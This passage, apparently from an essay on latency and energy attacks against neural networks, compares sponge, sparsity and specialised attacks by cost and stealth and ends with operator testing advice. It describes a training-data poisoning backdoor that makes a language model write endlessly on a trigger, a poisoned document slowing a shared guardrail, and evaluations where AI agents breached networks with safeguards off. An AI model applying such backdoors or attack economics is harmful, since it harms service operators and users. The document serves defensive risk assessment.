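The same reasoning applies to choosing between a narrow and a broad version of one attack, with measured values in place of some of the invented ones. Shapira and colleagues' pattern for YOLOv5 alone added 34.9 milliseconds to NMS on that detector and nothing on YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. Their pattern for all three added about 14 to 21 milliseconds on each. In a fleet with equal numbers of the three detectors, the broad pattern adds an average of 17.8 milliseconds and the narrow one 11.6. If both patterns take the same effort to prepare, the narrow one is better only when YOLOv5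 makes up more than about half of the fleet.

### Goals that change the ranking

An attacker who wants an immediate outage gains nothing from small delays that the system can absorb, so the sparsity attack in the example is useless to them unless it causes a queue to build up. Shared components are better targets for this purpose. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on guardrails, which are models that screen what other models read or write. The attack raised latency by a factor of up to 148, and a single poisoned document could delay other agents that used the same guardrail.

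The calculation also fails for safety-critical targets. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to delay one action by one vehicle might spend far more than the computation is worth. The number of uses is then 1, and the preparation cost hardly deters such an attacker.

Sparsity attacks seem suited to draining a battery slowly, because a device may process inputs for years and small losses add up. The attacker needs a delivery method that takes almost no effort, such as the fixed mask on a sensor. But where a specialised attack fits, it drains a battery faster too. NMTSloth's altered sentences used more than 30 times as much of a mobile device's battery as normal ones. A sparsity attack is the natural choice for a device that only runs a plain classifier on a zero-skipping chip, since the attacker can't make the classifier produce longer output or run extra layers.

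An attack that stays unnoticed for longer can be used more times. If the operator blocks the specialised attack after 5,000 uses on average and the sparsity attack after 100,000, an attacker facing the known target in the example loses 320 dollars with the specialised attack and gains 130 dollars with the sparsity attack. A sparsity attack can be hard to notice because it may raise energy use without any delay. On handwritten digits, the separate changes for spiking networks even made the network settle on its answer about 32 time steps earlier, out of 300. The mask took the attacker less work but was easier to notice, because it delayed the answer by about 42 steps and lowered accuracy from 98.2 to 90.2 percent.

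An attacker can check whether the inputs work only by querying the target beforehand, but those test queries can expose the attacker.

Specialised attacks can be hard to notice too. DrainCode, which Gu and colleagues review, plants material in the code collections that a programming model consults. It made the model's outputs 3 to 10 times as long, while the programs the model wrote kept 95 to 99 percent of their pass rate.

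An attack built into the model can affect every later input, or every input with a trigger, so the attacker needs access only once and does almost no work per use. Both kinds of attack can be built in this way, and the specialised ones again do more damage. SkipSponge, which edits a finished model's biases to remove zeros, raised energy use by 1.4 to 13.1 percent. It also survived two defences that its developers tried, unless they adapted those defences to look for altered biases. In another attack that Gu and colleagues cite, poisoning less than 1 percent of the training data made a language model write without stopping whenever it saw the trigger, and the effect survived later safety training. An output limit outside the model would still end the run, but an owner can't cap a sparsity attack like SkipSponge in the same way without limiting normal use of the chip.

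### Whether AI systems supply the missing expertise

Preparing an attack takes less skill and effort if an AI system can devise or adapt it. *L-AutoDA* (2024) used language models to design black-box attacks on classifiers, which had previously taken extensive manual work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences against adversarial images, and the best agent succeeded 21 percent of the time. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, but these attacks were designed to bypass a model's safeguards, not to slow it down.

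In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had three OpenAI models attack a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately left a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its median cost was 168 dollars. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

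The models' predecessors were much weaker only months earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier test network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI had estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Models still often fail on other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

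This is indirect evidence about latency attacks. Breaking into a network and slowing a neural network both require exploring an unfamiliar system and finding an overlooked weakness, but network intrusion involves software flaws and passwords, while a latency attack usually involves optimising an input against a model. The results may therefore be more informative about access than about attack design. An agent that can break into a company might also steal its model file, the capability that the 2021 ranking put furthest out of reach, and so make a white-box attack possible. But an intruder with that much control probably has simpler ways to cause an outage.

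More direct evidence exists only for text. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) compares two automated attackers that search for prompts to make language models write too much. Both can query the target and have access to its tokenizer, but not its weights. People designed both attackers, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an AI system could invent the method. Writing a potent prompt already takes little human skill, since a small model with no special training achieved much of the effect of Liu and colleagues' best attack. No one seems to have published a test of whether an AI agent can slow down an unfamiliar detector, adaptive network or zero-skipping chip.

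In the example above, cheaper expertise favours specialised attacks. If AI assistance cut the specialised attack's preparation cost from 500 to 50 dollars, it would break even against the known target at about 1,400 uses, before the sparsity attack does, so the sparsity attack would never be the best choice there. In the mixed fleet, the attacker would switch from the sparsity attack to the specialised one at about 17,000 uses instead of 187,000. AI assistance wouldn't make the specialised attack work on more systems unless it also helped the attacker adapt it to each one.

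### Which systems to test first

Attackers' skill is the least certain part of the calculation, so operators are safer setting the preparation cost to zero and ranking systems by how much damage an attack could do, how many times an attacker could repeat it, and how easily an outsider could reach the input.

By that standard, public text services with generous output limits rank near the top, especially under flat-fee pricing. So do systems that run unmodified open models, because an attacker can prepare inputs on an exact copy. A shared service that already runs close to capacity deserves an early test even if the expected amplification factor is small. The same goes for cars and robots with tight deadlines, where one late result could cause an accident. General risk rankings may miss these last cases. The 2021 study, for example, rated denial-of-service attacks as less severe than those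 that tamper with a system or disclose information.

Testing for sparsity attacks can usually wait. These attacks have almost no effect on an ordinary graphics processor, and the owner of a zero-skipping chip can check whether its worst-case energy use and latency fit the battery and the deadline before running any attack.

An operator can start testing with little effort by running a large set of ordinary inputs, recording which ones use the most resources, and comparing them with the average, much as Müller and Quiring picked their photographs. The operator can then try published attack code, and finally an attack tailored to the pipeline. For adaptive networks, Gu and colleagues point to DeepPerform, a tool that trains a generator to produce inputs close to the worst case, so that developers can check a model before they release it. The tests should run on the deployed system, with its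 real limits, queues and fallback rules.
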